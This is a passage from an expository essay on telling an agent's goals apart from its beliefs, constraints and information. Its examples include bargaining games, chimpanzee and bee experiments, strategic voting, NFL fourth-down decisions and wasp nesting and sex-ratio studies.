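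The observer can still learn something without assuming that the agent's beliefs are correct. Suppose 10% of proposers offer 25, 80% offer 50 and 10% offer 67. If only Manski's six types exist, the share of selfish proposers must be between 10% and 90%. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* proposes a way of running experiments that yields limits of this kind, though they usually don't determine the exact mix of types. Castillo, Cross and Freer show that theories of bargaining can also be tested when beliefs are subjective. Under their assumptions about responders' preferences and proposers' beliefs, a proposer's choices across ultimatum games must be consistent in much the same way as a shopper's.

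The same ambiguity arises when players move at the same time. Suppose two hunters each choose between a stag, worth 4 to each if both hunt it and nothing to someone who hunts it alone, and a rabbit, worth 3 for certain. A selfish hunter goes for the stag only if they think the partner is more than 75% likely to do so. For a hunter who values the partner's payoff as much as their own, the threshold is only 37.5%. A selfish hunter who trusts the partner can therefore make the same choice as a kind one who has doubts. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, found a similar equivalence in a computer model of this game. Agents cooperated when they reasoned about each other's plans, but so did simpler agents whose payoff functions gave weight to others.

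### Taking away the responder's choice

The dictator game removes the proposer's uncertainty about rejection by making the proposed division final, so a selfish dictator should give nothing. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) compared this game with the ultimatum game. When players divided real money, the outcomes of the two games differed significantly, and Forsythe and colleagues concluded that fairness alone could not explain offers in the ultimatum game.

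Selfishness alone could not explain the dictators' gifts either. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) reports that, with $10 to divide, 79% of dictators gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3.

Subtracting the average dictator-game offer from the average ultimatum offer isn't enough to measure strategic giving, because generosity and fear of rejection can motivate the same part of an offer. A proposer who would give 30 as a dictator, but thinks an ultimatum offer must be 40 to succeed, will offer 40 rather than the sum, 70. A wholly selfish proposer with the same belief will also offer 40, so the ultimatum offer alone doesn't show that the first proposer is generous.

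Dictators may also have beliefs about people outside the game, such as the experimenter. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suspected that some dictators gave money to avoid looking greedy or to be invited to future experiments. They gave most dictators an envelope containing ten one-dollar bills and ten slips of blank paper. Each dictator privately removed any ten items and returned the rest for a stranger. Two envelopes in each batch contained only paper, so a returned envelope with no money did not prove that someone had been selfish. Under these conditions, two-thirds of the dictators gave nothing, and only 2 of 36 gave half.

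The reason for the drop is uncertain. Bolton and colleagues directly tested whether being observed by the experimenter mattered and found no evidence that it did. They thought differences in the written instructions better explained the varying results.

Whether people give also depends on what else they can do. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to share or keep. Of the 24 dictators in this version, 71% gave something. When other dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, 35% gave something, and when they could take up to $5, only 10% did. In another version, dictators could again take up to $5, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail. Only 6% gave anything, and 66% neither gave nor took.

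If the original givers had simply wanted the recipient to have more money, they should have kept giving when they were also allowed to take $1. List suggests that the options affect what people think the situation demands. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice in the ordinary game, but it looks fairly decent when the dictator could have taken $5. Some dictators did not take as much as they could, so something other than money still mattered to them. But the size of a gift in one version of the game is a poor measure of how much the giver values the recipient's money.

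### Asking people what they expect

Manski's preferred remedy is to ask people for their beliefs as probabilities and combine the answers with their choices. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, tried this with a representative sample of Dutch adults. In their ultimatum game, 377 proposers chose among eight ways to divide €10. An equal split was not an option, and the nearest offers gave the responder €4.50 or €5.50. After choosing, the proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each offer. Another 335 people said which of the eight offers they would accept.

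The acceptance rate rose from 5% for the lowest offer to over 90% near the equal split, then fell to just over 55% when the proposer offered everything. Many proposers expected this drop, but on average their estimates of acceptance rates were substantially off.

Bellemare and colleagues estimated the proposers' goals in two ways, first using their stated beliefs and then assuming that they knew the true acceptance rates. They checked both sets of estimates against 260 people who played a dictator game with the same eight options. The model that assumed correct beliefs predicted that 67% of dictators would give nothing and that almost none would give €4.50, which was the most common gift. The model with stated beliefs predicted the dictators' choices quite well, though it underpredicted €4.50 and overpredicted €5.50. It was estimated without any data from dictators, so its accuracy is good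 evidence that it captured something about people's goals.

Bellemare and colleagues also used the model to predict the choices of non-working men. They predicted that young, highly educated men and older, less educated men would both mostly offer close to half in the ultimatum game, but that the younger men would give much less as dictators. They concluded that the younger men made fair offers because they expected low ones to be rejected, while the older men made them because they disliked inequality.

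Stated beliefs also have problems. Proposers gave lower acceptance rates when asked how many people would accept an offer than when asked how many would reject it, so the researchers had to estimate this effect and correct for it. They asked about beliefs after the offers, which kept the questions from influencing the choices, but some proposers may then have given answers that made their offers look sensible. Proposers who were more optimistic about acceptance also tended to be less bothered by having less than the other player, so treating beliefs and goals as independent would bias the estimates.

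### Changing one side's payoffs

The other remedy is to change a payoff that matters to only one kind of proposer, without changing the responder's behaviour. Suppose the experimenter promises the proposer 50 if the responder rejects the offer. The responder doesn't know about the promise, so the acceptance rates stay at 50% for an offer of 20 and 95% for an offer of 40. The selfish proposer now expects 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 from offering 20, and 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 50 = 59.5 from offering 40, so it lowers its offer. A proposer that offers 40 because it considers anything less unfair has no reason to change.

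Bolton and Zwick had run a similar experiment in 1995, though their players all knew the rules. First movers chose between an equal split of $4 and a split in their own favour, which ranged from $2.20 against $1.80 to $3.80 against 20 cents. In the ordinary game, a responder who rejected the unequal split left both players with nothing. In the other version, called the impunity game, a responder who rejected it lost their own share but the first mover kept theirs. In the last five of ten rounds, the first mover proposed the unequal split and the responder accepted it in 30% of the ordinary games and in all of the impunity games.

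First movers who could not be punished never chose the equal split in those rounds, which suggests that players made equal offers in the ordinary game because they feared rejection. This is puzzling because in the dictator experiments many people gave money away although nobody could punish them. Bolton and colleagues later found that dictators decide how much to give from the total available over the whole session, not separately for each game. The impunity players had ten games each, while the dictators in the earlier experiments had one. An observer who treats each round as a separate decision may therefore misread the player's goal.

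### Consequences outside the game

In 2001 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported results from ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% of the stake among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the Lamalera, who hunt whales in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rejected only one offer, although most were low. Some people among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half, which the researchers linked to local customs that oblige anyone who accepts a large gift to repay it.

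The low Machiguenga offers fit a selfish proposer who correctly expects the responder to accept. The results from the Aché of Paraguay are harder to interpret. Proposers offered about half on average, and responders rejected none of the 51 offers. The proposers may have been generous, or they may have expected responders to reject low offers. Hardly anyone made a low offer, so the observer cannot tell whether responders would have rejected one. Lehtinen's two-player example also lacks the choice that would settle the matter.

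Henrich and colleagues found that offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation beyond the family. Living this way might make people care more about fairness with strangers, but it might also teach them what strangers will accept, so the pattern across societies does not separate the two explanations either.

Players may also have expected consequences after the game. Zollman told Carroll that it is hard to keep choices secret in a small community, where neighbours may notice that someone suddenly has more money. Some players may also believe that a god will punish them for behaving badly. Suppose a proposer is sure that the responder would accept 20 but offers 40, giving up 20 within the game. If a reputation for meanness would lose the proposer 100 worth of help from neighbours, a 20% chance of being found out is enough to cancel the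 gain from the lower offer.

Zollman says a theorist can in principle include such consequences by modelling the god as another player. The theorist would need separate evidence, as with the unseen players in Bossert and Sprumont's household. An example would be evidence that people who say a god watches them make higher offers than neighbours who don't.

### Chimpanzees and the meaning of refusal

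Chimpanzees can't state their beliefs, so researchers must rely on the design of the experiment. In 2007 Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello let one chimpanzee, the proposer, choose between two trays of raisins, each divided between the proposer and a second chimpanzee, the responder. In one version, one tray held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder, and the other held five for each. The proposer pulled a tray part of the way, and the responder could pull it the rest of the way or leave it. Proposers usually chose selfishly, and responders accepted almost any offer that gave them some food. Jensen and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees maximise their own food and don't share people's concern for fairness.

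The responders' choices seem to be clearer evidence of what they wanted, because the responders had no further move to predict. They were much more likely to refuse an offer of no raisins, which suggests that they knew how to refuse. But refusing meant leaving the tray alone for a minute. When Patricia Smith and Alan Silberberg tested people in 2010 with a similar procedure and real money, people tended to reject unfair offers if refusing took one minute, but accepted them if it took five. If a minute feels much longer to a chimpanzee than to a person, the chimpanzees may have accepted because they disliked waiting, whatever they thought of the offer.

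Darby Proctor and colleagues reported a different result in 2013. Six chimpanzees learned to choose between two tokens, one standing for an equal division of food and the other for a division that favoured the proposer. In the ultimatum version, the partner had to hand the token to the experimenter before either animal got any food. In a version more like the dictator game, the partner did nothing. Proposers chose the equal token more often when they needed the partner's help.

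No responder refused an offer, so these proposers could not have learned during the experiment that selfish offers might fail. This makes it less clear that they chose fairly because they feared rejection, as some people do. Jensen and colleagues objected that the responders may not have understood that they could refuse. If they didn't, the animals were not really playing an ultimatum game. The proposers could still have expected refusals because of experience with the same partners outside the experiment, but the experiment didn't test this. A more direct test would first pair some proposers with a partner trained to refuse the selfish token and others with a partner trained to accept it. If expectations explain the fair choices, the first group should make more of them.

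### Voters who desert their favourite

In an election, a voter can have a good reason to vote for someone other than their favorite candidate. Suppose the candidate with the most votes wins, and a voter values a win by candidate A at 1, by B at 0.6 and by C at 0. One vote can change the result only if the leading candidates are tied or nearly tied. For simplicity, suppose A and B will never be in a close race with each other. The voter then compares the chance of a close race between A and C with 0.6 times the chance of a close race between B and C. Voting for B is better if a close race between B and C is more than 1⅔ times as likely as one between A and C.

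An observer who treats votes as preferences would wrongly conclude that this voter likes B best. Another voter might like B best and vote the same way. But if a voter cares only about who wins, a vote for B does show that B is not their least favourite of the three, because voting for the least favourite can never lead to a better result than voting for one of the others.

Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe (2013) estimated how common strategic voting was in a Japanese general election. They compared municipalities with similar populations in different electoral districts. Voters who always support their favourite should vote similarly across these municipalities if the candidates are similar. Strategic voters also consider who can win, so their votes should depend on the race across the whole district.

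"Inferring Strategic Voting" estimates that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of these strategic voters chose someone other than their favourite. Strategic voters consider which candidates could win, and their favourite is often one of them. Counting only those who vote for someone else would therefore greatly underestimate how many voters are strategic. The estimates are ranges because the same preferences can produce different election results, depending on which candidates voters expect to be in contention.

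### When hiding a goal pays

Some agents benefit from making observers believe they have a different goal. Suppose an investor can entrust $10 to a partner, whose work turns it into $30. An honest partner always returns half, while a selfish one wants as much money as possible. They play twice, and the investor stops investing if the partner ever keeps everything.

A selfish partner who keeps the first 30 gets nothing more, while one who returns 15 the first time and keeps everything the second time gets 15 + 30 = 45. Both selfish and honest partners therefore return half in the first round. Game theorists call it pooling when agents with different goals make the same choice. If the investor initially thinks there is a 70% chance that the partner is honest, that estimate is still 70% after the money comes back. The investor expects 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 from investing again, slightly more than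 the 10 at stake, and so invests again, which lets a selfish partner keep the second 30.

The observer can tell the two kinds of partner apart by making it unprofitable for a selfish partner to imitate an honest one. Suppose the first investment is 30 and grows to 90, while the second is still 10. A selfish partner now gets 90 by keeping everything in the first round, but only 45 + 30 = 75 by waiting until the second. Returning the money in the first round is then strong evidence of honesty. The partner's choice in the last round also distinguishes the two, because a selfish partner no longer has a reason to pretend, but by then the investor has already taken the risk.

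Both tests depend on what the partner expects next. If it expects a second investment of 20, which would grow to 60, waiting is worth 45 + 60 = 105, and the selfish partner will return the first 45 as well. If it believes the supposed last round will lead to further business, it may return the money then too.

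## Separating goals from constraints

Something can prevent an agent from doing what it would most like to do, even if its expectations are accurate. An observer who overlooks this obstacle will attribute the agent's choice to a different goal.

Suppose two people each decide how many hours a day to work, and x hours bring either of them a benefit of 12x − x², which is largest at six hours. The capped worker wants to maximise this benefit, but her employer allows at most four hours, so she works four. The reluctant worker has no limit on his hours but dislikes working, and his dislike subtracts 4 from the benefit of each hour. He therefore maximises 12x − x² − 4x, which is largest at x = 4, so he also works four hours, and the two will keep working the same hours as long as their circumstances don't change.

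Two changes would tell these workers apart, provided that the observer makes them one at a time.

| | Capped worker | Reluctant worker |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Cap raised to 5 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Benefit doubled | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Both changes together | 5 hours | 5 hours |

When the benefit doubles, the reluctant worker maximises 24x − 2x² − 4x and moves to five hours. The capped worker would like to work six hours, but the cap still prevents it. If the employer raised the cap to five hours and doubled the benefit in the same week, both would move to five hours, and the observer couldn't tell which one had been capped.

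The cost of 4 an hour makes the two workers match because it equals what the capped worker would gain per hour if the cap were slightly looser. At four hours, that gain is 12 − 2 × 4 = 4 an hour. Economists call it the shadow price of the limit. In problems like this one, where each extra unit brings less benefit than the last, an unlimited agent who bears a cost equal to the shadow price on every unit will choose the same amount as the limited agent. A single choice at a limit can therefore always be explained by a different goal and no limit.

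An observer can tell the two workers apart by changing their circumstances. The reluctant worker's price stays at 4, while the capped worker's falls to 2 when the cap rises to five hours, reaches zero at six, and rises to 8 if the benefit doubles under the old cap. The observer should therefore vary the limit and the stakes separately.

In a game, other players' choices may change an agent's incentives, which helps an observer separate its goals from its constraints. Suppose a product's price is 12 minus the total output of two firms, and the rival sells 4 units. A firm with no costs would like to sell 4, but its plant can make only 3. A firm with a unit cost of 2 and no capacity limit would also sell 3. If the rival cuts its output to 3, the firm with the small plant will stay at 3 units, while the firm with the unit cost will expand to 3.5. Without such a change, an observer estimating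 the first firm's payoffs might wrongly infer that it has a unit cost.

An observer who can't change a constraint can sometimes measure it. Roffé and Ginnobili's *Optimality Models and the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* discusses an example from 1964, in which C. S. Holling wanted to predict what size of prey a praying mantis would attack. He assumed that it would seek the most energy, and so the largest prey it could hold. He calculated that size from the geometry of the mantis's foreleg, which closes like a pincer and squeezes out anything too big. Real mantises attacked prey close to the predicted size. A preference for medium-sized prey could also explain these attacks, but it would not explain why the preferred size matched the one calculated from the leg.

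### Honeybees with part-filled crops

A honeybee carries nectar home in her crop, an internal pouch, and often leaves with it partly empty even when the flowers are still full. *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop* (Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston, 1985) compares two goals that might explain this. The experiment is a single-agent case, not a game, because the bee's best choice did not depend on any other agent's.

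One candidate goal was the net rate of energy gain, which is the energy a bee collects minus the energy she uses, divided by the total time for a trip, including time in the hive. The other was efficiency, which is the same net gain divided by the energy she uses. The bees typically spent almost four minutes in the hive between trips. A bee maximising her rate should collect a large load on each trip, so that she spends less time in the hive per milligram of nectar. Hive time matters much less to a bee maximising efficiency, because resting or walking there uses little energy. The weight of the nectar should matter more to her, since each milligram increases the energy she uses in flight by about 1% and she has to carry it to every later flower.

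The researchers trained 12 marked bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive. They refilled each flower after every visit, so the food never ran out. They used a sliding cover to control how long a bee had to fly between flowers, and gave each bee a different average, from about 4 to 50 seconds. A bee needed about 55 visits to fill her crop. With 20 seconds between flowers, a typical bee should make 55 visits to maximise her rate but only 19 to maximise efficiency.

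The bees stayed close to the efficiency predictions. When the researchers based each bee's prediction on her own flight and handling times, the rate model was clearly wrong (t = 8.54, p < 0.001), while the efficiency model did not differ significantly from the observations (t = 0.43). Efficiency also remained the better fit when they doubled or halved the assumed energy use. However, for every extra flower the efficiency model predicted, the bees visited only about two-thirds of a flower more, and a test on a sample of 12 could easily miss a modest error in the model.

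It is unclear why natural selection would favour efficiency, the ratio of energy gained to energy used, since a colony lives on the amount of food its workers bring back. Schmid-Hempel and colleagues suggested that the bees were limited in how much they could fly. They cited evidence that a worker's flight metabolism deteriorates as she flies, so she has a roughly fixed amount of flying in her life. If so, any energy she uses reduces how much foraging she can still do.

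*Time and energy constraints and the relationships between currencies in foraging theory* (Ydenberg, Welham and colleagues, 1994) compares an option that gains 2 joules for 1 joule spent with one that gains 5 for 3. Suppose the options are trips that take the same time, and a bee wants to bring home as much net energy as possible over her life.

| | Gain 2, spend 1 | Gain 5, spend 3 |
|---|---|---|
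| Net gain per trip | 1 | 2 |
| Net gain per joule spent | 1 | 0.67 |
| Lifetime total, if she has time for 10 trips | 10 | 20 |
| Lifetime total, if she can spend 30 joules | 30 | 20 |

The bee has the same goal in the last two rows. A limit on her time makes her look like a rate maximiser, and a limit on her energy makes her look like an efficiency maximiser.

Ydenberg and colleagues apply this reasoning to a day's work by an animal that feeds its young. They assume that the parent maximises the total food it delivers, but must eat enough to replace the energy it spends. They propose varying how fast the parent can feed itself. If it can refuel quickly, energy is less scarce, so it should work faster and less efficiently. In their calculation for a starling, raising the net rate of self-feeding from 5 to 40 watts reduces the best time to spend gathering food on each trip from 170 to 70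 seconds. A starling that aimed only for efficiency would have no reason to change, so the experiment could distinguish between the two goals, as raising the cap did for the two workers.

Such an experiment needs conditions in which rate and efficiency predict different behaviour, and early studies of bumblebees lacked them. *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?* (Charlton and Houston, 2010) re-analysed four studies that had supported rate maximisation and found that efficiency fitted just as well. In one of them, bees worked their way up foxglove stems and left after 4.55 flowers on average. The rate model predicted that they would leave after the fourth flower, and the efficiency model after the fifth.

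Charlton and Houston recommend changing the energy content of the food. Doubling the sugar doubles the gain from every option, so the option with the best ratio of gain to cost (the most efficient one) stays the same. The option with the best net rate can change because the costs subtracted from the gain don't double. This would distinguish a bee that maximizes net rate from one that maximizes efficiency, but it would not show whether a bee that behaved efficiently could fly only a limited amount in its lifetime.

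Another finding casts doubt on the honeybee model's assumption that carrying more nectar takes more energy. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* found that bees with the same weight of nectar in their crops used more energy when the food source was richer, and that the weight itself did not determine how much they used. If carrying nectar takes no extra energy, an efficient bee should fill her crop, because each additional flower spreads the energy used on the journey over more nectar. Josué Núñez had already proposed that bees return before their crops are full to exchange information about food with other workers. Saving time may matter too. *Foraging energetics of a nectar feeding ant* found that, in an ant that also returns with part-filled crops, saving time explained the behaviour better than individual efficiency did.

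### Football coaches on fourth down

In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. If the first three fall short, the coach usually has the team kick. Close to the opponent's goal line, the team tries a field goal, worth three points. Farther away, it punts, which gives up the ball but makes the opponent start farther back. The coach can instead "go for it" and use the fourth down to try to gain the remaining yards. If that fails, the opponent takes over where the play ended.

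Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, examined these decisions in the National Football League (NFL) because he expected them to be close to optimal. Winning is extremely valuable to teams, the same decision comes up often, and teams can see what their rivals do. Coaches earned about $3 million a year on average, and more than a fifth were replaced each year.

Romer used the first quarters of 732 games from 1998 to 2000 because the score and the clock have little effect on the best choice that early in a game. He estimated how many points each position on the field was worth to the team with the ball, allowing for what was likely to follow. Because teams rarely went for it on fourth down, he estimated their chances from similar plays on third down.

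Suppose a team is two yards from the goal line. A field goal is almost certain, while trying for a touchdown succeeds about three times in seven. After either kind of score, the opponent receives a kickoff, which makes the field goal worth 2.4 points and the touchdown 6.4. A failed attempt is worth about 1.5 points, because the opponent has to start from beside its own goal line. Going for it is therefore worth

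3/7 × 6.4 + 4/7 × 1.5 ≈ 3.6 points,

compared with 2.4 for kicking. Romer calculated that it would increase the team's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points, and that it was worthwhile whenever the chance of scoring exceeded about 18%. Teams in his sample were in this position nine times and kicked every time.

The same pattern held on the rest of the field, and it was too one-sided to come from random mistakes. Teams kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was better on average, but they went for it on only nine of the 1,604 where kicking was better.

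Some of the apparent caution may come from errors in the benchmark. Aaron Schatz of the website Football Outsiders told Scientific American that opponents would defend differently against a team that often went for it, which would change its success rate. Romer considered such responses and concluded that they did not alter his main result. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites later work showing that models can recommend too much aggression. For example, official records list both two inches and 71 inches to go as "1 yard". Coaches can see the difference and go for it more often when the distance is short, so the recorded success rate makes the longer attempts look easier than they are. These studies still find coaches too conservative, but by less than the simplest models imply.

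### Job security, risk or poor information

Romer left open whether coaches had a more complicated goal than winning or were failing to maximise. One possible goal is keeping their jobs. The Baseline Scenario (2009) points out that commentators call a failed attempt a bad decision even when the odds favoured it. The writer Michael Lewis, quoted in Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield*, called going for it "a risky career move".

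Going for it from the two-yard line adds 3 percentage points to the chance of winning but fails four times in seven. A coach who knows these odds will still kick if the blame for a failure matters more to him than about 5 percentage points of the chance of winning (3 ÷ 4/7). But a coach who cares only about winning will also kick if he wrongly believes that the chance of a touchdown is below 18%. As with the proposers in the ultimatum game, we cannot tell from the choice alone whether the goal or the belief explains it.

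A dislike of risk could also explain it. Marginal Revolution's *Do football coaches maximize returns?* (2006) quotes Romer's suggestion that people in football may care about their chance of winning during the game as well as about the result. Someone who cares only about the result should not mind whether the team keeps a 50% chance of winning or takes a gamble that is equally likely to leave it with 40% or 60%. A coach who suffers more from the fall to 40% than they enjoy the rise to 60% will avoid the gamble, because they are maximising something other than the team's chance of winning.

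Coaches with poor information may want to win but not know how often they should go for it. Romer raised this possibility too, and A View from the Beach's *go for it* (2011) quotes him as saying that those involved may "rely on experience and intuition rather than formal analysis". In that case the kicks reflect a limit on what coaches know or can calculate.

Sandholtz and colleagues estimated which attitude to risk would best fit coaches' decisions from 2014 to 2022. They assumed that a coach ranks options by a particular quantile of their possible values instead of the average. At the 30% quantile, for example, a coach judges each option by the value it falls short of no more than 30% of the time. At the two-yard line, going for it is worth only 1.5 points at any quantile below 4/7, so a coach who uses the 30% quantile, or even the median, will take the certain 2.4 points from the field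 goal, but one who uses a quantile above 4/7 will go for it.

The coaches' choices fitted low quantiles, so they acted as if they gave most weight to the worse outcomes. They were more willing to take risks in the opponent's half of the field than in their own, and the league became more willing to take risks over the nine seasons.

These estimates describe how cautious the choices were but don't explain the caution. The method assumes that every coach chooses optimally, so it counts fear of blame and bad arithmetic as dislike of risk. Sandholtz and colleagues acknowledge that a coach's true goal may combine winning, scoring, conforming and habit. Sometimes even the quantile can't be determined. A coach who always punts could have any quantile below a certain level, just as the capped worker could want six hours or sixty.

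The history since Romer's paper gives some further evidence. Lewis wrote for ESPN in 2006 that the paper had been online for more than four years, and Notre Dame Magazine reports that most NFL coaches knew of it. Yet the rate of fourth-down attempts stayed about the same between 2002 and 2006, according to Scientific American. In *What was lost?* (2019), Yam and Lopez knew of no evidence that coaches had changed their decisions in response to the published article. Sandholtz and colleagues cite Yam and Lopez's estimate that conservative choices reduced teams' wins by about 0.4 a year.

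If coaches had lacked only information, they would probably have changed sooner. A fixed dislike of risk does not explain why they later became bolder. Avoiding blame would explain both the delay and the change, because the spread of statistical analysis changed what coaches could be blamed for. The New York Times's "4th Down Bot", for example, published recommended choices during games, so viewers could see when a coach had kicked even though the odds favored going for it. But slow learning could also explain both, since a coach may know about a paper for years before trusting it or hiring someone who can apply it during a game.

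To separate these explanations, an observer would need to vary blame and information independently. The observer could compare coaches who receive the same statistical advice but differ in job security. If blame matters, those most at risk of dismissal should kick more often in the same situations. The observer could also give some coaches better advice in private, leaving the public's expectations unchanged. If those coaches then went for it more often, poor information must have been part of the cause.

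### Limits on memory and computation

Limits on what an agent can remember or work out are much harder to observe than a mantis's leg or an employer's rule about hours. The evidence for these limits is often the same choices they are supposed to explain.

In the earlier example, a player wins only half the rounds of a matching game against an opponent who alternates between left and right. The player may be unable to remember the opponent's last move, may find it too tiring to keep track, or may not care about winning. Forgetting is a constraint, while not caring is a difference in goals. Finding it tiring to keep track is like the reluctant worker's dislike of long hours.

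The experimenter could loosen the limit by displaying the opponent's last move on a screen. This should help the player who forgets, but it also saves effort for the player who finds remembering tiring, so both may start to win. Raising the prize should persuade the tired player to concentrate, and in principle it should do nothing for someone who can't remember. But people often remember more when they concentrate, so a larger prize may also loosen the limit. The observer could change the two workers' cap without changing the benefit, but when the limit is on memory or computation, there may be no way to change the limit and the incentive separately.

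A limit of this kind can also produce behaviour that looks like a steady preference. Suppose an agent faces two situations equally often. The best choice is 2 in one and 6 in the other, and the loss from a mistake is the square of the error. An agent that can't tell the situations apart does best by always choosing 4, so it looks like an agent that wants 4. If the second situation becomes three times as common as the first, the best single choice rises to 5. An agent that learns from experience should eventually switch to 5, while one that wants 4 will not.

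This test fails if natural selection produced the agent's rule and the agent can't revise it within its lifetime. *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology* (McNamara, Houston and Collins) explains that animals typically follow simple rules that work well in natural conditions but can misfire elsewhere. Some birds prefer to incubate the largest egg available, which is probably a good rule in the wild. In experiments, the same rule can lead them to sit on objects far too large to be eggs. Choosing the larger object does not show that the bird has a goal of incubating large objects, or that it has stopped trying to raise young.

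Dawkins, in *Constraints on Perfection*, discusses the similar case of moths that fly into candles. A moth that keeps a constant angle to a very distant light, such as a star, flies in a straight line. If it keeps the same angle to a nearby candle, it may spiral into the flame. Selection may not have had time to correct this, but Dawkins adds that it may never do so, because telling candles from stars could reduce a moth's fitness more, on average, than the small risk of burning does.

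McNamara and colleagues recommend testing animals only in the environment where their behaviour evolved. This avoids such misfires but makes the rule harder to detect, because under the stars a moth that follows its simple rule flies just like one that can work out the best route. The two fly differently near a candle, but there the rule-following moth's behaviour is a poor guide to what selection favoured.

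## Deciding what to revise when a prediction fails

When a prediction fails, the investigator has to decide whether to revise the assumptions about the agent's goal, options or information, or the claim that the agent is strategic. In biology, the genetics of the trait may also have kept selection from producing the predicted behaviour. The investigator can explain almost any failure in at least one of these ways, so a revised model's fit to the data that contradicted the old one is only weak evidence for it.

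### Digger wasps and the wrong options

Females of the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus* nest in burrows, which they stock with katydids (relatives of crickets) as food for their young. A female usually works alone, but sometimes two stock the same burrow. They fight whenever they meet, and only one of them lays an egg there.

Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins (1979), in *Evolutionarily stable nesting strategy in a digger wasp*, tried to explain this sharing with two models. Both rest on the principle that two ways of nesting can coexist only if they are equally successful on average. If one did better, selection would make it more common until the advantage disappeared.

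In the first model, a wasp either founds a burrow or joins a founder. Founders do better with a joiner than alone, so sharing benefits both wasps. The field data decisively contradicted this model.

In the second model, a wasp either digs a burrow or enters one that already exists. Diggers often have to abandon burrows that become temporarily unsuitable, and a wasp that later enters one saves herself the digging. But she can't tell an abandoned burrow from one that another wasp is still using, so she sometimes ends up sharing, which is worse for both wasps.

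Some invented figures show how the two options could balance. Suppose digging yields 1 egg per 100 hours, entering an abandoned burrow yields 1.4, and entering an occupied one yields 0.4. If x is the share of entered burrows that are occupied, entering yields 1.4 − x on average, which equals the yield from digging when x is 0.4. If more wasps start to enter, abandoned burrows become scarcer, x rises above 0.4, and digging becomes better.

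The second model keeps the first model's goal but changes the wasps' options and information. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, report that its predictions did not differ significantly from the observed behaviour in a New Hampshire population (χ² = 0.608, one degree of freedom). If the model were correct, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 44% of the time. The same model failed in a Michigan population.

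### Why a wasp might fight for what she has already spent

When they fought, the wasps seemed to be pursuing the wrong goal. Coleman and Gross (1992) discuss a burrow that contains five katydids, two brought by one wasp and three by the other. The winner gets all five. If each wasp's behaviour maximises her future reproduction, both should fight equally hard, because the prize is the same.

Dawkins and Brockmann (1980) found that each wasp seemed to fight according to how much she herself had contributed. According to Fagerström's (1982) summary in *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy*, the wasp that has invested least is the most likely to give up. Biologists use the term "Concorde fallacy" for continuing to invest in something because of what one has already spent on it. Curio (1987) explains that the name comes from the supersonic airliner, whose backers foresaw an economic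 disaster but carried on because stopping would have wasted the millions they had already invested.

A wasp with the right goal could still behave this way if her information were limited. Suppose she knows how many katydids she has brought but cannot count the ones already in the burrow, and that rivals bring two on average. Her own contribution is then her best clue to the total, so a wasp that brought two should expect the burrow to hold four, and a wasp that brought three should expect five. The second wasp will fight harder, although both are fighting for the burrow's future value and neither cares about the effort she has already put in.

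This explanation would be too convenient if nobody could test it. An investigator could add katydids to a burrow while its owner is away and see whether she then brings fewer. If she does, she can judge the burrow's contents, and ignorance no longer explains why she disregards them in a fight.

The payoffs may also be wrong. Sargent and Gross, in *Parental investment decision rules and the Concorde fallacy*, point out that if reproduction uses up some of an animal's capacity to reproduce later, past investment and future benefit are necessarily linked. Suppose each wasp can catch ten katydids in her life and has so far caught only those she brought to this burrow. The wasp that brought two can still catch eight, and the one that brought three can catch seven. The wasp that brought three would therefore lose less from a serious injury, so she can take more risks for the same five katydids.

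The two explanations make different predictions about a wasp that has worked hard on earlier burrows but brought little to this one. She should give up early if she fights according to what she thinks the burrow contains, but fight hard if she fights according to how much of her reproductive life remains. The fights alone cannot separate past investment from expected benefit, but Sargent and Gross proposed an experimental design for doing so.

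### *Melittobia* wasps and the missing sons

One of the worst-looking failures in the study of sex ratios involved *Melittobia*, a genus of tiny wasps that lay their eggs on the young of other wasps and bees. The sons mate on the host where they grew up, so Hamilton's model of competition between brothers should apply. In a natural population of *Melittobia australica*, the number of mothers on a host ranged from 1 to 36 and averaged 6.7. For seven mothers, Hamilton's formula, corrected for inbreeding in wasps, predicts 41% sons. But Iritani, West and Abe (2021), in *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios*, report that females of several species produce about 2% sons when alone and hardly any more when they share a host.

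An investigator could explain the failure by changing any of several parts of the model, but each change has further consequences.

| What the model might have wrong | Possible explanation | What else should then be true |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Behaviour maximises the output of the whole host | Mothers should produce few sons even among unrelated females |
| The options | Mothers cannot produce more sons | The share of sons should stay low in all conditions |
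| The payoffs | Males kill their rivals, so extra sons gain few mates | Mothers who produce more sons should gain nothing |
| The relatedness of the mothers | Mothers who share a host are usually close relatives | Mothers should produce more sons among unrelated females |

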